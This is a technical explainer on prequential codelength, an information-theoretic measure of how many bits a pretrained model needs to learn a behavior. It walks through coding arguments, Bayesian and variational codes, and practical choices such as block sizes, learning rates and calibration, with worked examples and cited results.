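# Prequential codelength as a measure of a behavior's complexity given a pretrained model

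## What it means to measure a behavior's complexity relative to a pretrained model

Prequential codelength is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct outputs for a set of examples when a model predicts each output after training only on the examples before it. The word "prequential" is short for "predictive sequential". Researchers use it to measure how much a model has to learn before it behaves in a new way. The codelength depends on both the model and the behavior, and pretraining can change it by a large factor.

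Without a model, the correct answers to 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions about everyday facts take about 2,000 bits to transmit, or two bits per question. A network with random weights needs about as many, because it starts by giving each option a probability of about one quarter and 1,000 examples are far too few to teach it English. A pretrained language model already has most of the facts and mainly needs to learn the format, so transmitting the same answers with its help might take fewer than 300 bits.

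These figures are illustrative, but *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama et al., 2019) measured a real gap using BERT, an early language model, and SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Encoding the answers to 80,000 questions took 102.4 kilobits when BERT had been pretrained only on raw text, and 31.7 kilobits when it had also been trained on other labeled tasks, most of them in question-and-answer form. The final F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, rose only from 86.5 to 87.1. Part of the reduction in codelength arose because BERT without the extra training had no trained output layer for picking out answers, so the first 10,000 labels had to be encoded using a uniform guess. A network of similar design with no pretraining reached an F1 score of only 14.9, even after training on the entire set.

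### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the probability of a label

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, the network receives an input and assigns probabilities to the possible outputs. An algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make the correct output more probable. The correct output is called the example's label, and it can be a category such as "noun" or a paragraph of text.

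During pretraining, a language model learns to predict words across a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples that demonstrate one behavior, such as answering questions in French or solving arithmetic problems.

For a four-option multiple-choice question, the model assigns each option a probability, and the four probabilities sum to one. For a text label, the model predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole label is the product of the token probabilities. A three-token label whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36.

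### From probabilities to bits

A code assigns each possible label a string of zeros and ones. If one label takes the string "0", every other string has to begin with "1" so that the receiver can tell where one label ends and the next begins. The string "0" therefore rules out half of the strings of any greater length. In general, a string of ℓ digits rules out a fraction 2^−ℓ of them. These fractions cannot sum to more than one, a rule known as Kraft's inequality, so only a few labels can have short strings.

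The sensible policy is to give each label room in proportion to its probability. A label of probability p then gets a string of length

codelength = −log₂ p bits.

A label to which the model assigns probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits. A label with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.01 takes about 6.6. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that any probability distribution defines a code in this way, and the code is optimal to within one bit. Fractions of a bit are meaningful because a practical scheme encodes a long sequence as a whole and rounds only once. Probabilities multiply and their logarithms add, so the three-token answer above takes 1 + 0.32 + 0.15 = 1.47 bits, which equals −log₂ 0.36.

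Machine learning software already computes this number as cross-entropy loss, the standard training objective for classifiers and language models. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Most software uses the natural logarithm, so the loss is in nats. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits, so a loss of 0.35 nats per example is about 0.5 bits per example. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to turn ordinary training logs into codelengths.

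Average codelength is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so overconfidence increases it. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" nine times in ten, and the exceptions can't be predicted from the input. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 averages 0.47 bits per label. A model that gives it 0.99 has the same accuracy but averages 0.68 bits, because each exception takes 6.6 bits to encode.

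### Kolmogorov complexity and its conditional form

Codelength under one model is a practical stand-in for a more general measure, Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, since a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity near one million bits, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it.

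The conditional form, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as additional input. Providing y can increase the complexity of x by at most a small constant, and it can reduce it greatly. For example, a French translation is far less complex given the English original than on its own. If x is the list of labels in a dataset, and y contains the inputs and the weights of a pretrained model, then K(x | y) measures how much more information is needed to produce the labels, which is what "complexity relative to a pretrained model" ought to mean.

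Changing the programming language changes the complexity of x by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This is because a program written for one general-purpose machine will run on another if an interpreter of fixed length precedes it. The guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* credits this result, the invariance theorem, to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin, and reports that many regard its proof as the birth of the field.

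No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. If one did, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with complexity above one million bits, and print it. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that requires more than a million. This contradiction rules out the algorithm, and the same reasoning applies to the conditional form. In practice, a search through all shorter programs can never safely stop, because some of them run forever and no general test identifies which ones.

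Any program that prints x still gives an upper bound on K(x), since K(x) is no larger than the program's length. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, apply this reasoning to tasks instead of strings. They define the complexity of a task, conditional on a model's weights, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task given access to those weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The true conditional complexity of that score is therefore at most 4,358 bits on their chosen machine, a Python interpreter with its libraries excluded from the program's length. It may be lower,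 since nobody can prove that no shorter program exists. The result depends heavily on the pretrained weights. With the smaller Olmo3-7B, the best accuracy from any program the team tried was 67.6% with pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones.

### What the two parties share and what the sender transmits

Prequential codelength gives an upper bound of the same kind. In the usual account, a sender has the full dataset and a receiver has only the inputs. Both have the same starting weights and the same training procedure, including the optimizer, its settings and any random seeds. The sender transmits only the labels, and both train their copies of the model in step as the labels arrive, so the receiver can reproduce the final weights without being sent them.

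For a pretrained model, this arrangement amounts to a decision about what to charge for. The information that pretraining stored in the weights is free, however many terabytes of text it came from. So are the inputs, since the object of interest is how the model learns to respond to a question and not how it learns to predict which questions people ask. What remains is the price of the labels:

K(labels | inputs, starting weights) ≤ prequential codelength + length of the training program + constant.

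The full codelength also includes the length of the training program, since the shared procedure has to be written down. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) suggests the length of the source code and its supporting libraries as an upper bound on this term. The term is the same for every behavior measured with the same procedure, so it cancels when behaviors are compared, and researchers usually report only the label bits. Leaving it out is reasonable only if the procedure is general, because a training script that contained the answers would transmit them without adding to the reported codelength.

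The bound is closer to the true value in some cases than in others. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), by Blier and Ollivier, reports a favorable case in which networks trained from scratch encoded the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 4.10 kilobits, about 2% of the uncompressed length. Unfavorable cases are easy to construct. Suppose the input is a number n and the label is the nth digit of π. A few lines of code generate every label, so the conditional complexity is tiny. But a language model fine-tuned on 1,000 such pairs would very likely find no pattern, and would still need about 3.3 bits per digit, the same as for random digits. The codelength therefore measures complexity for a particular learner. This is a weakness for estimating K, but much less of one for understanding what that learner will learn easily.

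### A behavior and the dataset that stands for it

A behavior is a way of responding to inputs, including inputs that no one has written down yet, but calculating a codelength requires a finite list of examples. A probability distribution over pairs of inputs and target outputs therefore represents the behavior, and the examples are a sample from that distribution.

Two samples of the same behavior will have somewhat different codelengths, because one may contain harder questions or have them in a more helpful order. Donoway and colleagues therefore treat the codelength of a single dataset as an estimate of an average over all the datasets that the distribution could have produced. One dataset can also fit several behaviors. A thousand short questions with French answers are consistent with both "always answer in French" and "answer in French when the question is short". The two behaviors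 have identical codelengths on this dataset but would have different ones on a sample that included long questions.

The choice of distribution also determines which answers count as correct. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several acceptable replies, among them "4" and "A simple addition problem". A model may be able to give either, and some of the bits in the labels specify which one is correct for the behavior being measured.

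### The learning curve and two ways to read it

Averaging over samples gives the learning curve, which plots L(n), the expected loss on a fresh example after training on n examples, against n. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) calls it the loss-data curve and uses it as a common framework for comparing measures. The curves for the multiple-choice questions at the start of this section might look like this.

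| Examples trained on | Loss with random weights (bits) | Loss with pretrained weights (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.90 | 0.20 |

The pretrained model starts at 1.50 bits because its predictions are still spread over different forms the answer could take. Ten examples remove most of that uncertainty, and the model improves more slowly afterward.

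One candidate measure of complexity is the total number of bits. The label of example i costs L(i − 1) on average, since the model has trained on i − 1 examples by then, and the expected prequential codelength of n examples is the sum

L(0) + L(1) + … + L(n − 1),

which is the area under the learning curve up to n. With straight lines between the rows of the table, 1,000 examples cost about 1,945 bits with random weights and about 276 bits with pretrained ones.

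The other candidate is the example count to threshold, which is the smallest n at which L(n) falls to a chosen level ε. Whitney and colleagues call it ε sample complexity. With ε at 0.5 bits, the pretrained model in the table reaches the threshold after about 40 examples, while the network with random weights does not reach it within 1,000.

### Why researchers want such a number

One reason to measure complexity this way is to predict which behaviors training will favor. Fine-tuning data usually fits more than one behavior, as the French example shows, so something other than the data determines which one the model learns. A common hypothesis is that neural networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that they tend to learn the simpler of the rules that fit. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports a related bias in GPT-2 language models, which gave higher probability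 to sequences of low complexity even with random weights, and did so more strongly after pretraining. That experiment tested the sequences a model generates, not the behaviors it learns in fine-tuning. To apply the hypothesis to fine-tuning, researchers need a definition of "simple" that takes the pretrained weights into account. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) offers one based on prequential coding, in which a simple model is one that can be learned from few samples.

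Another reason to measure complexity relative to a pretrained model is to find out which abilities are easy to bring out. A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because nothing in the prompt brought the ability out, and its score before fine-tuning can be the same in both cases. The difference matters for safety because, as Donoway and colleagues argue, a person with little data and computing power may be able to unlock a latent ability, whereas teaching an absent one takes more of both. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release would want to know how many bits or examples it would take to get each dangerous behavior from the model.

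## How a dataset is transmitted while the model learns it

A sum of losses counts as a codelength only if a receiver could recover the labels from a message of that length. Prequential coding meets this condition because each prediction depends only on labels the receiver has already decoded.

### The protocol, step by step

Most accounts name the sender Alice and the receiver Bob. Both start with the inputs x₁ to xₙ, the starting weights θ₀ and the training procedure A. Only Alice has the labels y₁ to yₙ. For each example i they go through four steps:

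1. Alice and Bob each run the current model, with weights θᵢ₋₁, on the input xᵢ. They get the same probability for every possible label.
2. Alice encodes the correct label yᵢ with the code that those probabilities define.
3. Bob, who has calculated the same code, decodes the label.
4. Both train their copies on the pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), which gives both of them the weights θᵢ.

The prequential codelength is the total over all the labels:

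L = −log₂ p(y₁ | x₁, θ₀) − log₂ p(y₂ | x₂, θ₁) − … − log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ, θₙ₋₁).

Suppose the labels are "yes" or "no", and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 on the first example, then 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99 as it learns.

| Example | Probability of the correct label | Bits for this label | Total bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 1.40 |
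| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.41 |

A uniform code, which gives each answer a probability of one half every time, would need 4 bits.

Alice can't send a hundredth of a bit, so she uses a method called arithmetic coding to encode all four labels in one message. She starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities, with "yes" at the lower end. If all four labels are "yes", the first narrows the interval to 0–0.5, the second to 0–0.4, the third to 0–0.38 and the fourth to 0–0.3762. She then sends enough binary digits to specify a number inside the final interval. Here she needs only "00", since every binary fraction that begins with those digits lies below 0.25. Bob sees that the number falls in the "yes" part of the first division, trains on that label, calculates the second division, and repeats the process for the remaining labels. Rounding adds at most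 two bits to the whole message, which is negligible for a large dataset.

In practice, researchers compute the codelength without transmitting any data. They record the loss on each example before the model trains on it and add up the losses, as Donoway and colleagues describe. If training goes through the data several times, only the losses from the first pass count, because by the second pass the model has already trained on the labels. When a model trains on batches, every label in a batch is encoded with the weights from before that batch's update. Some studies use much larger blocks to save computation.

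The procedure gives a valid code for any learning method. Multiplying the four probabilities in the table gives 0.3762, the probability that the model and its training procedure together assign to this sequence of labels. This multiplication applies the chain rule of probability, which *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (He and Lin, 2020) uses to define prequential coding. A different sequence would have led to different updates and a different product, and the products for all 16 possible sequences sum to one. If Alice trained on a label before encoding it, the products would sum to more than one and Bob could not decode the message.

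Every bit of the message encodes a label, as Yang and colleagues point out, but Bob also ends up with Alice's final weights. Donoway and colleagues note that sending a large language model's weights directly could take billions of bits.

### Origins in forecasting and data compression

The statistician A. P. Dawid, who named the approach, presented it in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, as a general approach to statistical theory aimed at assessing forecasts. The tutorial abstract *Prequential Analysis* describes the method as comparing one-step-ahead forecasts with what then happened, so that no observation contributes to its own forecast. Cross-validation, in which a model trains on part of the data and predicts the rest, also has this property, but it lets example 1 help predict example 2 in one round and example 2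 help predict example 1 in another. Prequential analysis does not allow this, and neither can any code that a receiver decodes in order.

The idea's use in compression dates from the same year. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) credit the online code, another name for the prequential code, to 1984 work by the information theorist Jorma Rissanen. Rissanen had introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978, which favors the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the description of the model itself.

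### Codelength as prior weight

The codelength has a simple meaning when the learner is Bayesian. Suppose the learner has a list of rules, each of which gives one definite label for every input, and assigns the rules prior weights that sum to one. One rule on the list produces the labels, without noise. To predict a label, the learner discards the rules that have already made a mistake, then gives each possible label a probability equal to the fraction of the remaining weight on rules that predict it.

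Let Wᵢ be the total prior weight of the rules that fit the first i labels, so that W₀ = 1. The rules that can still vote on label i have a total weight of Wᵢ₋₁, and those that vote for the correct label have a total weight of Wᵢ. The correct label therefore has probability Wᵢ / Wᵢ₋₁, and the codelength is

L = −log₂ (W₁/W₀ × W₂/W₁ × … × Wₙ/Wₙ₋₁) = −log₂ Wₙ,

because every intermediate term cancels. The total number of bits depends only on the prior weight of all the rules that fit the data. The true rule is always one of them, so Wₙ is at least as large as its weight, and

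L ≤ −log₂ (prior weight of the true rule).

With 1,024 equally weighted rules, the labels take at most 10 bits in total, however many there are. If four rules fit the whole dataset, the total is −log₂(4/1,024) = 8 bits. The order of the examples doesn't affect the total, because the same rules remain at the end. If the labels are noisy and each rule gives probabilities instead of definite answers, then by a similar argument the total exceeds the true rule's codelength by at most −log₂ of that rule's weight.

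Codelength is a natural measure of how far a behavior lies from what a pretrained model already expects. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(new‖old), is the standard measure of how far learning has moved the weights a learner assigns to rules. It is the average of log₂(new weight / old weight) under the new weights. In the noiseless case, learning sets the weight of every rule that contradicts the data to zero and multiplies the weights of the surviving rules by 1/Wₙ, where Wₙ is their total old weight. The divergence is therefore −log₂ Wₙ, which equals the codelength. It is only loosely a distance, because swapping the two distributions generally changes its value.

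The prior weights of rules that behave alike add up. Many settings of a network's parameters produce the same answers, and a behavior takes few bits to learn if those settings together have a large prior weight, even when each one has a tiny share. With enough varied examples, the only rules still consistent with the data are those that agree on essentially every input the distribution produces. The codelength then approaches −log₂ of the behavior's total prior weight.

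### Why gradient training only approximates this

Fine-tuning keeps one setting of the model's parameters and adjusts it a little after each example or batch, rather than keeping a list of rules and discarding the ones that fail. He and Lin distinguish two prequential codes that illustrate this difference. A Bayesian mixture code averages the predictions of all parameter settings according to their current weights. A maximum likelihood plug-in code predicts with the single setting that best fits the data so far.

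A plug-in code and a Bayesian mixture can give very different codelengths for the same tosses of a coin of unknown bias. After two heads, the plug-in code predicts heads with certainty, so a tail on the third toss would take infinitely many bits. A Bayesian mixture that starts with all biases equally likely assigns the three tosses probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, for a total of about 3.6 bits. If the tail comes first, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and the total is the same.

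Neural networks usually fall between the two. They predict with a single setting of the weights, but training normally stops well before they become certain of everything they have seen. They may also need many examples to reject a rule that a single example contradicts. With 1,024 rules, a network could therefore use far more than 10 bits, and its total would depend on the order of the examples.

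In classical statistics, the choice of code matters little once there is enough data. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, show that mixture and predictive codes reach the same optimal length, apart from terms that vanish as the data grow. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* gives this shared length for n labels as nH + (d/2) log₂ n plus a bounded term, where H is the average number of bits per label that no model can remove and d is the number of parameters. The formula assumes, among other things, that the data come from the model and that different parameters give different predictions. Deep networks usually satisfy none of its assumptions. For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 labels, the second term alone would be about 7.8 million bits, while a uniform code for ten classes needs about 166,000.

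An exact Bayesian code for a large network is impractical to compute because it requires averaging over every possible setting of the weights. He and Lin approximated one for a network that generates images of handwritten digits. Their approximation compressed well only when the prior's standard deviation was close to 0.1, and it did best when they removed the prior. This is evidence about the approximation and the chosen priors more than about Bayesian coding itself, but it shows that a convenient prior over weights can be a poor choice.

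Part of the Bayesian interpretation still holds for gradient training. The starting weights and the training procedure together assign a probability to every possible sequence of labels, and the codelength is −log₂ of the probability of the actual sequence. A short codelength means the pretrained model was already disposed to learn those labels. However, gradient training does not guarantee that the codelength will stay below −log₂ of some fixed prior weight.

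### How much one label can tell

The codelength of a "yes" or "no" label can be much larger than one bit. Suppose that 1,024 equally weighted rules are still possible, and only one of them gives "yes" for the next input. The learner then assigns "yes" a probability of 1/1,024. A "yes" label would take 10 bits to encode and would identify the rule, while a "no" label would take about 0.0014 bits and eliminate one rule.

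In both cases the cost equals the information gained about the rule. What is limited to one bit is the average. By the learner's own probabilities, this label will cost 10 bits once in 1,024 times and almost nothing otherwise, for an average of about 0.011 bits. In general, the expected information that a label Y gives about the rule h is their mutual information,

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h) ≤ H(Y),

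where H(Y) is the entropy of the label, meaning its average codelength under the learner's predictions. For a binary label H(Y) is at most one bit. The most informative input is one on which 512 rules give "yes" and 512 give "no", because either answer then provides exactly one bit. Identifying one rule out of 1,024 therefore takes at least 10 binary labels on average, although a lucky surprise can do it in one.

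Donoway and colleagues discuss the same puzzle, but part of their treatment is wrong. Their Proposition 5.2 considers m equally weighted rules and k possible labels. It concludes that one example can contribute log k bits to excess description length, their measure of what a model learns from its training data, while improving generalization by log m bits. The intended lesson is that a label with little entropy can settle a great deal of uncertainty. The proposition makes two assumptions:

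- Exactly one rule gives the correct label for the input.
- Each possible label has the support of exactly m/k rules.

Together they require m/k = 1, so the number of rules must equal the number of labels. The two quantities in the conclusion are then equal, and a binary label can distinguish between only two rules.

The proposition adds that, without the even split, one example can contribute at most the smaller of log k and log m. The 10-bit "yes" is a counterexample. With k = 2 and m = 1,024, the stated limit is one bit, but the example contributes 10 bits because the learner makes no errors afterward and the whole codelength counts as excess. The paper's appendix also correctly states that a single diagnostic example can contribute up to log m bits.

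The inequality above shows that the mutual information I(Y; h) cannot exceed the label's entropy H(Y). Section 6.2 of the paper incorrectly claims that I(Y; h) can be as large as log m even when H(Y) is small. A particular improbable label can provide log m bits, but mutual information is an average over possible labels.

The paper's broader argument, that a few examples may be enough to bring out an ability a model already has, does not depend on the error. In language model fine-tuning, a label is often a whole passage of text, which can have many bits of entropy, so a single example can select among many latent behaviors. A small amount of information can also have a large cumulative effect. Suppose every new input splits the 1,024 rules evenly between two labels, and also evenly splits the rules that fit the labels so far, until one rule is left. A learner that updates needs 10 bits for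 the first 10 labels and then predicts perfectly. A frozen copy of the starting model would need one bit for every label, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 labels.

### Two-part and variational codes

Alice could instead train the model first and send Bob the result. In a two-part code she transmits the final weights θ and then the labels, encoded with those weights:

L = L(θ) − log₂ p(y₁ | x₁, θ) − … − log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ, θ).

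This separates the bits that describe the model from the bits that describe the data, but it wastes some. In the example with 1,024 rules, Alice always needs 10 bits to name a rule. If four rules fit the data, the Bayesian prequential code needs only 8. The two extra bits specify which of the four Alice chose, which Bob doesn't need to know to recover the labels.

Sending a neural network's weights wastes a huge number of bits, because a vast number of weight settings give nearly identical predictions. At the usual 32 bits per weight, a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits to send. Alice can save one bit per weight each time she doubles the rounding step, but eventually the rounding makes the predictions worse, so the labels take more bits to send. Yang and colleagues note that the choice of precision affects the result.

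A variational code chooses the precision automatically. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. Alice then describes a distribution β instead of a single setting, at a total cost of

L = KL(β‖α) + the average codelength of the labels when the weights come from β.

As Voita and Titov explain, weights that Alice is uncertain about take fewer bits to transmit, because they do not need to be precise. The bits-back argument explains why. Alice has to pick one setting from β, and she can let another message she wants to send determine the choice. Once Bob has the labels, he can reconstruct β, see which setting she picked, and read off the extra message. The bits used for the arbitrary part of the choice are therefore not lost. In the example with four surviving rules, spreading β evenly over the four gives KL(β‖α) = 8 bits, the same as the Bayesian prequential code.

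*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that every two-part code is equivalent to a variational code in which β puts all its probability on one hypothesis. A variational code is shortest when β is the exact Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights after learning from all the labels. Its length then equals that of the Bayesian mixture code, which by the chain rule equals the length of a Bayesian learner's prequential code. In practice β has to take a simple form, such as an independent normal distribution for each weight, and the code gets longer the more β differs from the posterior.

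Variational codes are less convenient for measuring complexity relative to a pretrained model. The prior α would have to represent what pretraining learned, for example by centering on the pretrained weights, and researchers would have to choose how far each weight can move before the code gets much longer. Researchers don't have to make this choice with the prequential code, because the pretrained model makes the first prediction directly.

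### The image-classification comparison of 2018

Blier and Ollivier compared these codes in 2018 on two standard image datasets, MNIST (60,000 labeled training digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes). The networks were not pretrained and are small by current standards, but the results are still useful for comparing several codes on the same labels.

| Code | MNIST (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
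|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.28 | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 34.6 | 93.3% |

Blier and Ollivier calculated the two-part figures from other researchers' networks. The figures are lower bounds because they count the bits for the weights but not for the labels. The compressed networks came from work on fitting models onto small devices, and they still took far more bits than the uniform code. The random-subspace method needs fewer bits because it trains only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which determine all the weights through a random projection that Bob can regenerate from a seed. But its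 accuracy is much lower, and the missing label bits could be substantial. For the variational code on MNIST, the paper's main text gives 24.1 kilobits, although one of its tables gives 22.2.

The variational result surprised Blier and Ollivier because variational training directly minimizes the variational codelength. An ordinary network with a prequential code compressed MNIST about six times better and CIFAR-10 twice as well. The variational code also favored small networks with poor accuracy. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimization may have been imperfect, that the simple form of β may have been too far from the true posterior, or that even the exact Bayesian code may have been long. They thought the prior was an unlikely cause, since several priors gave similar results, and they left the question open.

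The gap does not appear in every experiment. Voita and Titov used both codes on classifiers that predict parts of speech from a language model's internal representations. For one layer of the language model, the variational code took 85 kilobits and the prequential code took 96. The classifiers had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, which made them larger than the networks that gave Blier and Ollivier their shortest variational codes. The variational version used a prior that favored removing unneeded neurons.

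The prequential code was inefficient for the early labels in CIFAR-10. A large network trained on a few dozen images can assign high probability to wrong labels for the next ones, and encoding the correct labels then takes more bits than a uniform code would. The best network predicted better than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but its total codelength didn't drop below the uniform code's until about 5,000. A Bayesian mixture that gave the uniform code half of its prior weight would never have been more than one bit longer than the uniform code.

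Blier and Ollivier shortened the code by switching between models, using whichever one encoded each block of labels best and adding the few bits needed to tell Bob which one it was. This cut the total from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits. Switching between copies of a single network that had trained for different lengths of time did almost as well, at 34.9 kilobits. The final network and its accuracy were the same in each case, so nearly a quarter of the original codelength came from poor predictions early in training.

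Ordinary training can make a network memorize random labels perfectly, even though they contain no pattern to learn. Blier and Ollivier also trained a network on random MNIST labels with the variational objective. The codelength approached that of the uniform code, and the weights held almost no information. With the true labels, the codelength fell well below the uniform level, and about half of it was information in the weights. A counting argument shows that no other code could have done much better on the random labels. There are far fewer short messages than possible label sequences, so the probability that any given code saves more than 21 bits over the uniform code on a random sequence of any length is less than one in a million.

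## Measurement choices that change the codelength

Two researchers who measure the same behavior on the same pretrained model can report quite different codelengths. Both can be valid, because any code that a receiver can decode gives an upper bound on the conditional complexity of the labels. Researchers who want the tightest bound should use whichever learner gives the shortest code, but those who want to know how easily ordinary fine-tuning produces a behavior should use ordinary fine-tuning and keep the procedure the same for every behavior.

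### The measurement as an algorithm

For a language model, the measurement has four steps:

1. Choose the pretrained weights, the prompt format, the optimizer and its settings, and a random seed. Shuffle the examples.
2. Run the current model on the next batch. For every label token, including the one that ends the answer, add −log₂ of its probability to a running total.
3. Train on the batch and, optionally, on earlier examples.
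4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no examples remain.

The codelength has to include the end token because a receiver could not otherwise tell whether "1" is a complete answer or the start of "12". Training software usually logs the average loss per token, so the researcher has to multiply each batch's average by the number of scored tokens and convert the result from nats to bits.

### Updating after every batch or retraining on blocks

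Many studies use a block-wise estimator instead. The researcher chooses block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < n and encodes the first t₁ labels with a uniform code over K classes. At each boundary tₛ, the model goes back to its starting weights and trains on all tₛ examples so far. It then encodes the whole next block without further updates. The codelength is

L = t₁ log₂ K + Σₛ Bₛ,

where Bₛ is the number of bits for labels tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁ under the weights trained on the first tₛ examples. Voita and Titov placed the first boundary at 0.1 percent of the dataset and roughly doubled it each time, to 0.2 percent, 0.4 percent and so on, until the eleventh reached 100 percent.

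Doubling the block size saves a lot of computation. With 1,000 examples and boundaries at 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 640, the training sets contain 1,270 examples in total, compared with 499,500 when retraining after every example.

Encoding in blocks increases the codelength, because the last label in a block takes as many bits on average as the first, even though a model trained on the rest of the block would have predicted it better. In the opening section's multiple-choice example, the pretrained model's loss is 1.50 bits at the start, 0.60 after 10 examples, 0.30 after 100 and 0.20 after 1,000. The area under that curve is about 276 bits. If the pretrained model encodes the first block, boundaries at 10 and 100 give 10 × 1.50 + 90 × 0.60 + 900 × 0.30 = 339 bits. Boundaries at 10, 20, 40 and so on give about 303 bits. If the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion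 to 1/√n, doubling the block size each time overstates that part's contribution to the codelength by about 21%.

Large batches have the same effect. With a batch size of 64, the first 64 labels in this example take 96 bits to encode instead of about 38.

Retraining has an advantage over a single pass because the model can train on the earlier examples many times before it predicts the next block. In a single pass, replay shortens the code by having the model also train, after each new batch, on earlier examples, whose labels the receiver already has. Extra epochs after the first pass do not shorten the code.

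*Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) compared these approaches on image classification, with 100 to 250 random combinations of settings per method. Replay gave the shortest codes over a wide range of computing budgets, except on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where retraining from scratch did better at the largest budgets. The suggested explanation is the warm-starting problem, in which a network trained first on part of the data ends up generalizing less well than one trained on all of it from scratch. These networks began with random weights, so the experiment doesn't show how large the difference is for a pretrained language model.

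### The first labels

Encoding the first block with a uniform code makes sense for a new classifier, which has learned nothing yet. This adds little to the codelength when the block is small. In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech experiment, the first block was 0.1% of the data, or about 950 labels in 45 classes. Encoding them uniformly takes about 5.2 kilobits, out of a total codelength of 96 kilobits for one layer of the language model.

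A pretrained language model can make zero-shot predictions, before any training on the behavior. If it gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 each time, encoding the answers to 100 four-option questions takes about 15 bits. A uniform code would take 200 bits, so the codelength would not reflect what pretraining contributed.

The uniform code can also be shorter than the model's code. A model that gives most of its probability to full-sentence answers might give the correct letter a probability of only 0.01, so encoding that letter takes 6.6 bits instead of 2. The uniform code is shorter here only because it restricts the answer to four letters without counting the bits needed to convey that restriction to the receiver. Free text has no such short list, and a uniform code over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 16.6 bits per token.

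The zero-shot prediction is therefore the better choice for measuring complexity relative to a pretrained model. A researcher who adds an output layer with random weights cannot use it, and the codelength then includes the extra bits needed to learn the new layer.

### Learning rate and calibration

A learning rate that is too low lengthens the code because the loss stays near its starting value for longer. A rate that is too high can also lengthen it, by making the model overconfident or unstable after the first few updates. Donoway and colleagues contradict themselves about which rate gives the longer code. They associate it with an aggressive rate in the main text, but with a rate ten times smaller in an appendix proof. Neither claim holds in general, and the code is probably shortest at some intermediate rate. A researcher who tries only one rate may mistake a poor setting for a complex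 behavior.

Overconfidence increases the codelength. A label to which the model gives a probability of one in a million adds 20 bits, as much as 40 labels at half a bit each. Calibration reduces this increase by scaling the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, which changes its confidence but not its ranking of the answers. In the 2022 study, Bornschein and colleagues introduced forward calibration, which adjusts the scale by one small step after encoding each batch, so it uses only labels the receiver already has. They also tested label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less than full certainty, and weight standardization, which normalizes the weights of convolutional layers.

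| Technique added | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) | CIFAR-100 (kilobits) | ImageNet (megabits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 149.2 | 3.36 |
| Forward calibration | 45.9 | 145.3 | 3.27 |
| Label smoothing | 46.3 | 148.3 | 3.29 |
| Weight standardization | 38.1 | 134.3 | not tested |
| All of those tested | 33.6 | 128.5 | 3.19 |

The combined techniques shortened the CIFAR-10 code by 28% with the same data and basic architecture. Calibration alone accounted for only 2 to 3% on each dataset.

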